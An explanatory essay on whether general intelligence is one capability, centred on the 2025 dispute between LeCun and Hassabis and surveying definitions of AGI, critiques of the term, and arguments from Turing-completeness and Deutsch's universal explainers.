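# Whether general intelligence is one capability, and what the dispute over calling it "complete BS" shows

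## What LeCun and Hassabis said, and the words they used differently

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine whose intelligence is general, unlike a program that does one thing, such as play chess. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it, though they define it differently. Under most definitions, a machine has general intelligence if it can do what people do. These definitions assume that people have general intelligence, and in December 2025 two of the best-known researchers in the field disagreed publicly about whether people do.

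Histories of the term "artificial general intelligence" usually begin with Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. It caught on only after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel took it up in the early 2000s. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) credits those two with popularising it, and notes that in 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson was still writing of "strong AI" and "human-level artificial intelligence" for much the same thing. In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formal measure they named universal intelligence, which is how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, with Demis Hassabis. The 2025 dispute centred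 on whether someone had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, two terms Legg had helped establish.

### The exchange

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and in December 2025 he was about to leave Meta after twelve years. In *EP20* (2025), an interview released on 15 December by the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialised and only looks general to those who have it. The fullest press account, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, reports that he used those two words about the concept. The podcast's own description of the episode quotes him using almost the same words about the plan to reach superintelligence by training ever larger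 language models (the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots) on ever more data. These are separate criticisms, because a person could think the concept sound and the plan hopeless, or the reverse.

Hassabis replied on X on 22 December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He called brains "extremely general". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, but by generality he meant what a system could learn in principle, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine (an idealised mathematical model of a computer) can carry out any computation. LeCun had offered chess as proof of how limited people are, but Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented the game.

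Elon Musk joined in the same day with a post that read "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He gave no reasons, although Goldfeder and colleagues later attributed the whole Turing-machine argument to both him and Hassabis.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary", and he had a fair case. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Daedalus*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He says that what people really mean by AGI is human-level AI, and adds, "So it's the word general that I just don't agree with." Taken at face value, this leaves very little to dispute, since both men expect machines to match human intelligence and LeCun objects only to the usual name for it.

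The paper that LeCun co-wrote in February 2026 is harder to read as a dispute about words. Goldfeder and colleagues (LeCun is the third of four authors) deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the phrase, to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that people have neither ability. Even if the brain does approximate a Turing machine, which they think far from obvious, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They would replace AGI as the field's goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the capacity to learn to exceed people at any task people can do and also to learn useful tasks that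 people cannot do. Their claim that people's ability to adapt is limited can be true or false whatever that ability is called.

### An older complaint

LeCun had held this view since at least August 2019, when he told Lex Fridman on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*) that he did not like the term AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general, whereas people are "ridiculously specialized". Fridman's reply anticipated much of the later debate. He said he was impressed that people can learn in so many different domains and somehow integrate what they learn, even if the range is not arbitrarily wide. LeCun did not dispute that people learn many things, but replied that these are a tiny fraction of what there is to learn, and that people do not notice because they cannot imagine the rest.

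By February 2025 LeCun had an official substitute for the term AGI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he calls AGI a misnomer and says that his group at Meta prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, pronounced like the French word for friend. He was blunter at another event during his Meta years, saying "I hate that term", according to Columbia Engineering. After leaving Meta, he started a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. At a summit in India in February 2026, he still said that "we don't have general intelligence at all" and named adaptability as the hallmark of true intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

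LeCun's complaint has stayed the same for more than six years, which is at least some evidence that he didn't improvise it on a podcast. His proposed replacement has changed much more. He tells Manyika that AMI means the kind of intelligence found in animals as well as people, which need not reach human level. For the more advanced kind, he says he prefers "artificial super intelligence" because it doesn't depend on any assumption about what human intelligence is like. In the paper, SAI requires a system that can learn to beat people at everything they do. A machine as intelligent as a cat might qualify as AMI but would be nowhere near SAI. Agreeing with LeCun that "AGI" is a bad name therefore doesn't settle which of these concepts it was a bad name for.

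### Four things "general" can mean

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis comes from using "general" in different senses. For example, whether an educated adult who has never learned to play chess has general intelligence depends on which sense is meant.

It might mean that her abilities are *as wide as human abilities*. She talks, reads, plans a journey, recognises faces and finds her way about a strange kitchen. She can't play chess, but neither can most people, so she easily meets a standard set by the ordinary adult. If the standard is everything that any human being can do, she fails it, and so does everyone else. Goldfeder and colleagues notice the same ambiguity. People sometimes call human intelligence general because the average educated person can do a wide range of things, and sometimes because humanity as a whole can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics.

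It might mean that she *can learn many things*. If someone taught her the rules of chess and gave her a few months, she would play a passable game. She could have spent those months learning Portuguese or bookkeeping instead. Fridman uses this sense, in which her being unable to play chess today is not evidence against her general intelligence.

Calling a person's intelligence general might mean that she can, in principle, learn anything computable, given unlimited time and materials. With enough paper and pencils, she could work through a printout of a chess program one instruction at a time until it produced a move. Her moves would be as good as the machine's, though each would take longer than a lifetime. This shows only that she can carry out a computation someone else has written down. Hassabis makes the stronger claim that a system of this kind could *learn* anything computable if it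 also had the data. Neither claim takes her actual speed or memory into account.

Calling her general might instead mean that she is *good at everything*. In that sense she is not general, and chess lessons will not make her so, since the best human players lose to programs that run on cheap hardware. People also designed chess for themselves, and she would presumably do much worse on tasks that weren't designed with human minds in view.

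The same woman, with the same abilities, is therefore general in the second sense, arguably in the third, and certainly not in the fourth. Whether she is general in the first sense depends on the standard used. Hassabis's post is about the third sense. LeCun's remark to Manyika that no system can solve every problem in the world is about the fourth, and hardly anyone would dispute it. When LeCun says that AGI really means human-level AI, he is attributing the first sense to other people and complaining that they chose the wrong word for it.

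Universal intelligence, the term Hassabis accused LeCun of mixing in, is close to the fourth sense but not identical to it. Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent a score, so a system can have more or less universal intelligence without being good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues take it to require strong ability across all computable environments, and reject it as a goal because nothing with finite resources could meet that requirement. That is a reasonable objection to using universal intelligence as a goal, but a weaker one to using it as a scale.

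The two sides are closest on the second sense, but they still disagree about more than words. Goldfeder and colleagues say this notion is close to their own SAI. They object to calling it general because, in their view, people adapt superbly to the kinds of task that mattered in evolution but cannot adapt to many others at a high level. How far practice would take the woman outside that range, and whether the range has a limit, are factual questions.

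### Two questions for sorting definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues also sort the definitions of AGI now in use, and their scheme holds up whether or not one accepts their conclusions. They ask whether each definition requires a system to be able to *do* the tasks straight away or to be able to *learn* them. They also ask which tasks it covers: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Two answers to the first question and four to the second make eight possible positions.

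OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition requires performance and uses economic value to decide which tasks matter. Hassabis described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", according to a 2024 article by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that Goldfeder and colleagues cite. His definition also requires performance, but across the range of human cognitive tasks, apparently leaving out physical skills. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which requires performance across all computable environments.

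On the learning side, François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains for the experience and built-in knowledge it uses. He would benchmark this against human intelligence. SAI belongs on the same side but has a wider scope, which the paper describes slightly inconsistently. In the abstract, SAI covers anything *important* that people can do. In the formal definition, it covers *any* task that people can do, and usefulness is a condition only for tasks beyond human reach. The paper acknowledges that it does not yet define what makes a task useful or important. The table follows the wording of each definition.

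| Which tasks? | The system must do them | The system must be able to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Hassabis's post of December 2025 |
| Anything important | | SAI |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis's definition of 2024 | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency |
| Anything important that humans can do | OpenAI's charter | |

Hassabis has used two very different meanings of general intelligence. One is the ability to do nearly every cognitive task that people do, and the other is the ability, in principle, to learn anything computable. A machine could have the first ability and be unable to learn a new task, or have the second and currently do nothing of interest. Hassabis defended the second meaning against LeCun, but that defense does not by itself support a goal stated in terms of the first.

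The choice between defining intelligence by doing or by learning also affects what counts as evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a definition based on learning can be tested by measuring how fast a system picks up new tasks, while one based on doing requires an ever-growing list of tasks. The two definitions can also lead one person to judge the same models differently. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs.

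These differences in wording also affect forecasts. In December 2025, Legg spoke of a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, that could arrive as early as 2028. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within about five years. LeCun calls people who expect it in a year or two delusional, and he told an audience at Davos that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). These forecasts differ, but they don't all refer to the same event.

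Goldfeder and colleagues mention a possible third question, whether a system that performs like a person also understands or experiences anything, but set it aside because they see no test that could answer it. Neither LeCun nor Hassabis relied on it in their exchange.

Sorting definitions in this way shows which of them compete and which only share a name, but not whether "general intelligence" names one capability, several, or none. There may be a single capacity, most likely a capacity to learn, that people have in large measure and a machine could have too. In that case, the definitions are rival attempts to describe it. Or people may have several separate abilities that occur together in humans, while a machine could have some without the others. Or LeCun may be right that the phrase is a flattering name for whatever human beings happen to be able to do.

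## The case for giving up the concept

Critics give two different reasons for giving up the concept of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, think that no mind is general, so the phrase describes nothing. Others object to the way people use the term AGI, which they think has no agreed meaning and mainly serves those who promise to build it. Either argument could be right without the other. Human minds might be as general as Hassabis believes, for example, even if "AGI" has no agreed meaning.

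### The argument that no mind is general

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with evolution. They argue that natural selection prepared people to excel at a limited range of tasks, those that mattered for survival in the physical world. That range looks complete to people because they can only set themselves problems they can grasp, so the tasks they think of are largely the same as the tasks they can attempt. They call this the "illusion of generality" and suspect that vanity helps to sustain it.

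They also argue that the reasoning is circular. People define general ability as the ability to do the sorts of things humans do, then cite humans as the model of general ability. Humans almost inevitably count as general under that definition, just as bats would under one based on what bats do.

The charge of circularity is fair when someone argues that general intelligence must be possible because people have it, and by "general" means only "like people". That argument shows only that human intelligence is possible. Humans can still serve as a standard. The metre was once the length of a metal bar kept near Paris, and although it was uninformative to say that the bar was a metre long, people could still use it to measure a table. Similarly, a machine can meet or miss the standard of a well-educated adult. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, two groups of researchers, one led by Dan Hendrycks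 and the other by Meredith Ringel Morris at Google DeepMind, defend a human standard by arguing that people are the only example of general intelligence we have. The circularity charge weakens that defence, which assumes that human intelligence is general, but the standard can still be used under the plainer name "human-level".

### What could count against the blind spots

The claim about blind spots needs more care. If it means that people overlook the tasks they fail at, it is wrong, because people know about many of their limits. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than any human. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) mentions large-scale arithmetic, which is easy for machines. People noticed both limits and built sonar and calculators.

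There may still be tasks that people cannot even think of. Nobody can give an example, because naming a task requires thinking of it, but that doesn't make the claim false. A dog presumably has no idea that it is failing at algebra, and it would be surprising if humans were the first animals without such a gap. Since no example could support the claim, researchers need some other consequence of it that they can check, and whether there is one depends on how much the claim covers.

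On a weak reading, the claim that humans are specialised means only that almost all possible functions are beyond what a human brain could represent. Goldfeder and colleagues argue this, and a later section covers the mathematics. But the same is true of every finite system, so no discovery about people could count against the claim, and it gives no reason to call people specialised rather than merely finite.

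On a stronger reading, there are many orderly, learnable tasks that some finite system could master but that people cannot learn to do well however long they practise. Researchers could test this by generating tasks with a procedure that ignores human interests, keeping the ones on which some machine does well, and seeing how far people get with practice. The claim that humans are narrow specialists would be hard to defend if people reached a respectable standard on most of these tasks, but LeCun would be right about something substantial if they stalled on most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues report no such test and rely mainly on chess. Chess does help their case in one respect, because until strong programs existed nobody could tell how far the best players fell short of what was possible. But they picked a game at which machines excel, and one such game cannot show how much people are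 missing overall.

The evolutionary step has a similar gap, since nobody has defined the range of tasks that evolution prepared people for. If that range includes advanced mathematics, it is enormous, and if it doesn't, people have adapted beyond it. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people are bad at mathematics, as they are at chess, compared with what is possible, but they would have to show it.

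Even if the blind spots are real, pointing to them only takes away one reason for believing in general intelligence. People would feel general with or without blind spots, so the feeling is not evidence either way. That is a good answer to anyone who believes in general intelligence because their own mind feels general. But Hassabis argues from what a Turing machine can compute and from what people have invented, and the blind-spot argument doesn't answer either point.

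Majumdar offers a more precise way to put what is right in LeCun's complaint. On this account, generality is always relative to a task distribution, meaning the set of tasks on which someone judges a system, with the weight each one gets. The definition is an average:

G<sub>μ</sub>(A; B) = E<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here A is the system, and B is its budget of computation, memory, examples, time and outside tools. The task τ is drawn from the distribution μ, and Π is the system's score on that task. G is the system's expected score on a task drawn from μ. Without μ, G has no value, so "people are general" is incomplete, like "Lyon is to the north". In these terms, LeCun and Hassabis disagree because LeCun fixes B at what a person really has and lets μ cover everything, while Hassabis lets B grow without limit. Majumdar's single-author preprint also makes much stronger claims, for instance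 that an arbitrarily small shift in the task distribution can make a system lose its generality, but the point about μ doesn't depend on them. That point leads to a milder verdict than LeCun's, that claims of generality without a stated distribution are undefined rather than false.

### Three demands on a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues also judge existing definitions of AGI against three criteria. They say a definition should be *feasible*, because a goal that nobody could reach even in theory has doubtful value. It should be *internally consistent*, meaning that anything called general must really be general. It should also be *assessable*, meaning that it suggests subgoals and strategies and supplies a clear metric of progress. They conclude that all seven definitions they list fail.

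| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's group: the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general; the definition is also too narrow |
| Hassabis in 2024: nearly any cognitive task humans can do | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
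| OpenAI's charter wording, credited to Morris's group | Not consistent | Covers only work with economic value |
| The same wording, credited to OpenAI | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |
| Morris's group: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources could not support it |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Finite resources could not support strong ability in every computable environment |

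OpenAI's definition appears twice with different verdicts. Goldfeder and colleagues warn that a definition can fail in several ways and that they name only one of them, so the verdicts are compatible, but the repetition looks like an oversight.

A more serious problem is that no definition of general intelligence could meet the demands for both feasibility and consistency. A definition that covers every task is judged infeasible, because no finite system can do everything well, and one that covers fewer is judged inconsistent, because its author calls it general when it isn't. These verdicts assume that "general" can only mean "covering everything", but ordinary usage is much looser, since a general hospital doesn't treat every disease.

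The verdict on Chollet shows how little can depend on the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues say that their own proposal, SAI, is closest to his definition. They disagree with him about measuring progress against human intelligence, but the fault they record in the table is the word "general". Without that word his definition would apparently pass, because it rests on learning, which gives it the kind of metric they want, and they don't call it infeasible.

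The definition from Hendrycks's group is a better test of whether "not truly general" means "not useful", because the group has applied it to AI systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes how Hendrycks and his co-authors took the ten broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in a standard theory of human cognition and adapted the human tests for machines. The systems they tested in 2025 had very uneven profiles, strong on tasks that depend on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. A list of the tasks these systems do well would have hidden that unevenness, which the group found using a definition that had supposedly failed.

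Aguilera Briones also rates five families of AGI definition on how well they could settle public claims. The criteria include whether competent judges would agree on a test's outcome and whether the definition includes breadth. The highest ratings go to the families that Hendrycks's group and Chollet represent, both of which Goldfeder and colleagues reject as inconsistent. The ratings prove little about which definition is best, because one author both chose the criteria and did the rating, and independent raters have yet to apply the criteria. Still, a definition can evidently be useful without covering everything.

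The verdict on the definition from Morris's group looks mistaken even on its own terms. The definition requires performing a wide range of tasks at human level or better. People already do this, each with one finite brain, so finite resources alone can't rule it out. SAI also doesn't meet the demand for assessability as easily as its authors suggest, because nobody can measure how quickly a system learns "useful" tasks while that word remains undefined.

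One objection is that the dispute is only about a word. Goldfeder and colleagues raise this themselves and reply that semantics matter a great deal when the word names the goal of an entire field. They say a wrong idea of generality obscures how to build such an intelligence and tempts people to set the goal too low by imitating humans. The worry about low goals is sound, since a field that only wanted to match people would neglect tasks that no person can do unaided. But this is an objection to human-level ability as a goal, and it would be just as good if everyone had always called that goal "human-level AI". The claim that the word obscures how to build such an intelligence is harder to believe, because their main example of a field going astray is its convergence on one kind of language model, which they explain by shared tools and benchmarks.

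### Gopnik's reason

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, agrees with LeCun's conclusion, but her argument concerns abilities within the human range rather than tasks outside it. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She says that different problems call for different abilities, and that some of those abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

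She explained the conflict more fully in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), using a distinction from computer science. To *explore* is to try things to find out how the world works, and to *exploit* is to use what one already knows to get something done. Her example was a video of her two-year-old son, who had a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado and turned it over, and very little of it reached his mouth. A child intent on eating would have learned less about avocados. She thinks IQ tests mostly reflect how well people do at school, and that someone who readily gives up old beliefs when new evidence contradicts them would probably score lower.

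Gopnik argued in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) that humans evolved a long, protected childhood because it gives them time to explore broadly before they have to pursue goals. The abstract of her Santa Fe Institute lecture, *Transmission versus truth* (2025), adds old age, when people turn to caregiving and passing on culture. On her account, each period of life brings motives and abilities that are in tension with those of the others.

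If Gopnik is right about these trade-offs, they are good evidence against a single quantity that people have more or less of, but weaker evidence against general intelligence as a capacity to cope with almost anything. According to the same abstract, the full course of human development allows people to adapt as well as possible to changing and variable environments. That sounds much like generality, achieved through different abilities at different ages. Gopnik also compares development to simulated annealing, a single search method whose setting changes over time, so that it begins with large random jumps and gradually settles into small adjustments. Her remark about IQ was an aside, offered without data. When her host, Tyler Cowen, objected that openness to experience correlates positively with IQ, she replied that personality research also treats its own measures as real things.

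### The argument about use

Gopnik has also called AGI "a very good marketing slogan", and other critics base their whole case on complaints of this kind. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe following. They note that Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no pithy one-sentence definition. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter, but its leaked agreement with Microsoft used a different test, whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender also argue that the promise of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, the AI infrastructure project announced beside President Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives had passed.

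The profit figure is an awkward example for them because it is the least vague definition of AGI anyone has proposed, though it is clearly not a definition of intelligence. A company could therefore define AGI precisely and still choose a definition that serves its own interests.

The term's history is better evidence that its meaning has shifted to suit the technology. Mitchell (2024), writing in *Science*, recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. When physical work proved much harder for machines than chess, researchers narrowed the definition to "cognitive" tasks. *Scientific American* reports that the definition has narrowed further, to whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. It also quotes Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when the term was catching on and remembers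 it as "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those pursuing the real goal and everybody else.

Mitchell reports that AI researchers hotly debate whether AGI means anything coherent, and that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence. She says most cognitive scientists would describe intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialised capabilities, mostly adapted to an evolutionary niche. LeCun could agree about the niche but not about the general capabilities. Mitchell calls for more science and does not ask anyone to drop the term. She compares the study of superintelligent machines to astrobiology, which also has to make predictions about something nobody has seen.

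The most detailed argument for dropping AGI as a goal comes from sixteen researchers. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, do not claim that the term is meaningless. They claim that a field steers badly by it, and they describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- A shared word gives a false impression of agreement.
- Vague goals produce weak experiments, since almost any result can pass as progress when nobody has said what would count as failure.
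- Researchers present judgements about which abilities are worth having as if they were purely technical.
- Money or luck selects goals that have little merit of their own.
- Developers point to a tool's flexibility in order to put off deciding what it is for, which the paper calls "generality debt".
- A few well-funded companies set the direction, and other disciplines and the people affected have little say.

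They find eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the number of tasks, the variety of data, whether the system has seen the test material before, and whether its performance surprises people. They want many specific goals instead of a single one.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. They praise the graded levels of AGI that Morris's group proposed, and admit that they "cannot rule out" a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they argue that the term now carries so many hopes and fears that careful definitions can't control how people take it. That may be true, but they don't measure it. They also describe chasing benchmark scores and making untestable claims as common faults of AI research in general. To show that talk of AGI makes these faults worse, someone would have to compare research framed around AGI with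 research that isn't. The computer scientist Ben Recht raises a more modest version of the worry in the *Science News* article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, where he says that a continued focus on imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI already has on society.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) gives a reason to think better definitions of AGI would not be enough. When companies present AGI as the next stage of human history and themselves as its necessary stewards, their critics end up arguing in the companies' terms.

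### Whether the disagreement can end

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that some concepts are "essentially contested". Competent people disagree endlessly about what these concepts mean, and no side is simply confused, because the concepts both describe and praise. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, retell his example of a championship with no scoreboard. The team that wins is the one "playing the game best", but each team has its own style, and supporters argue with evidence and passion over which team that is but rarely agree.

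Aguilera Briones applies the idea to general intelligence. The term is a compliment, the concept has many parts, new cases can change it, and rivals use it while knowing that others dispute it. If the comparison holds, more evidence of what machines can do will not by itself end the argument. Aguilera Briones illustrates this with the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the same evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim can hold under a performance-based definition but fails under those of Hendrycks's group and Chollet. Under an economic definition like OpenAI's, it stays undecided until someone shows that machines are replacing labour on a large scale.

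Aguilera Briones claims only a partial fit with Gallie's account and leaves open one of Gallie's conditions, that the rivals recognise a shared exemplar. The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis seems to fail that condition, because LeCun denies that the human mind, the obvious exemplar of general intelligence, is an example of it at all. Gallie's category is also in doubt. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, concludes that attempts to show that such concepts exist "have arguably failed".

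Even if the concept fit Gallie's account perfectly, that would be a poor reason to give it up. Gallie's examples came from art, politics and morality, and nobody proposes to give up the concept of art. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to using a contested topic as a target, not to contested topics as such. They cite the view that disputes about privacy are useful because they let the concept adapt to new technology.

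They also compare intelligence with health, since both words carry judgements about which conditions are desirable. But a defender of general intelligence can use the comparison to argue for keeping the concept. Health has vague borders and no single scale, and a marathon runner may have a superb heart and ruined knees, yet malaria makes people less healthy under any definition. The World Health Organization's founding definition requires complete physical, mental and social well-being, which hardly anyone has. Most people would conclude that this standard is too high, and a defender could say the same of LeCun's standard of generality, which no mind could meet. Gopnik's favourite analogy also helps the defender. She likens general intelligence to life, which scientists once expected to be one simple thing. Biologists stopped looking for that one thing when life turned out to involve many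 processes, but they still use the word.

Some people already apply "general intelligence" in this relaxed way. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that, by reasonable standards, some AI systems are generally intelligent. But the comparison with health is limited, because "health" is a useful word partly because the things it covers affect one another. A failing heart, for example, damages the kidneys and the lungs. The parts of general intelligence would need to affect one another in a similar way. They may do so in people but not in machines, as the combination of wide knowledge and poor memory that Hendrycks's group found in 2025 suggests. In that case the phrase could be a fair description of a person but a misleading one of a computer program.

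## The case that general intelligence is one capacity to learn anything

If people's abilities all came from one ability to learn, that would be a simple explanation for why they are related. A woman who learned Portuguese, bookkeeping and chess would have used the same capacity for all three, and her skills would mostly depend on how she had spent her time. Demis Hassabis, the physicist David Deutsch and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each defend a version of this idea, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed it as a formula.

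### What Hassabis's argument needs

Hassabis's claim that a general system could learn anything computable is about its architecture, or basic design, rather than what it has learned so far. In the post that The Decoder quotes, he says that human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) are approximate Turing machines. In this sense, an untrained model is as general as a trained one.

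Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a model of a person calculating by hand. It has a tape divided into squares, as long as the job requires, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the machine does next. For example, if the machine is in state 3 and the square holds a 1, it writes a 0, moves one square left and goes into state 5. The machine never does anything more complicated than this, yet nobody has found a definite step-by-step procedure for calculating something that a Turing machine can't carry out.

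Turing also showed that one machine can compute anything the others can. It reads a description of another machine from its tape and imitates that machine step by step. To make it do something new, a user changes the tape, not the rules, much as people install programs on a laptop without rewiring it. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything this universal machine can.

Strictly speaking, nothing with a fixed amount of memory is Turing-complete. Such a device can't even check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas, because it has to remember how many are still open and will eventually run out of memory. A person with an unlimited supply of notepads can do it. This is why Hassabis calls brains *approximate* Turing machines and adds the condition "given enough time and memory".

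Very simple systems can also be Turing-complete. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules about their neighbours, is Turing-complete if the grid is unlimited, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. So Turing-completeness can't be general intelligence by itself. Hassabis needs a further step, from being able to *run* any program to being able to *learn* any program.

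### Running a program and finding one

To learn from data, a system needs a way to choose among the many rules that fit. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a puzzle in which someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and has to predict the next one. The rule 2k, where k is the position in the sequence, gives 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same first four numbers and then gives 58. A Turing-complete system can run either rule if someone supplies it, but Turing completeness gives it no reason to prefer 10 to 58.

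Hassabis could reply that a Turing-complete system can run a program that learns. The learning program could try every possible program up to some length, give each a fixed time to run, and discard those that don't fit the data. If the right program is among them, and enough data arrive to rule out the others, this search will find it. But the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length. At 100 bits, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, there are roughly 10<sup>30</sup> of them, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

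If there is no limit on the programs, no computable system can learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable because this procedure computes it, yet the program gets every digit wrong, however many digits it has processed. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, mentions the broader result that no computable intelligence can perform well in all environments.

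This refutes Hassabis's wording but hardly weakens what he probably meant. Producing the sequence that defeats a learner requires running a copy of that learner, and few things in nature work like that. He can still claim that a good learner will eventually pick up the sorts of regularity that occur in the world. That is much more plausible, but it depends on what the world is like and on whether the learner's way of choosing among rules suits it. The Turing machine argument doesn't help with either.

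### LeCun's concession

In his reply to Hassabis on X, LeCun conceded that a properly trained person with an unlimited supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, and so could in principle run any program. He argued that efficiency under real limits matters more, and that such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems. The doubts that Goldfeder and colleagues raise about the brain don't contradict his concession, because it covers a person with pens and paper rather than a brain alone.

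The inefficiency is real. A person executing one instruction every ten seconds would need more than 300 years to do what a cheap processor does in a second. If people could do a task only this way, it would be odd to count it among their abilities.

But speed and memory come in degrees, and people extend both with better notation, calculators and colleagues. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* grants that people with computers or in organisations come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, although it adds that institutions have their own blind spots. LeCun's reply therefore leaves open how many of the things people can't do would just take them too long, and how many they could never do with any amount of help. Deutsch thinks all of them would just take too long.

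### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can come to understand anything that anyone could explain. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he divides his argument into hardware and software. Brains are Turing-complete hardware, he says, so their only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use it to speed up their own thinking.

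Some ideas might still be beyond human minds at any speed. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that any special equipment needed to grasp such an idea would have to be some kind of computer, so engineers could in principle build a device that computed the same signals and connect it to a human brain, giving the person the missing ability.

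On this view, a mind either can explain things in general or can't, and the only differences among minds that can are in speed, memory and what they have learned. In the essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch describes the function that distinguishes human brains as qualitatively different from all other functions of physical systems. He also thinks that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, and that AGIs would be people, according to the summary of a talk (Deutsch and Siskin, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*). He and Hassabis both start from Turing-completeness, but Deutsch doesn't think today's AI models have this general capacity to explain.

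The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't, for example, total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could all have worked out the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain damage can limit a person, but that a problem affecting 24% of the population must lie in the software. He compared these adults to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to badly enough to learn it. When Deutsch's own relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

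Patel also asked about a cat that works out, without having seen it done, how to open a door by jumping from a countertop onto the handle. He suggested that if the cat has a limited form of creativity, people might too. Deutsch denied that this was creativity. He said that animals inherit programs sophisticated enough to handle unfamiliar settings, and that another animal with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. He added that cats can't tell stories, and he regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

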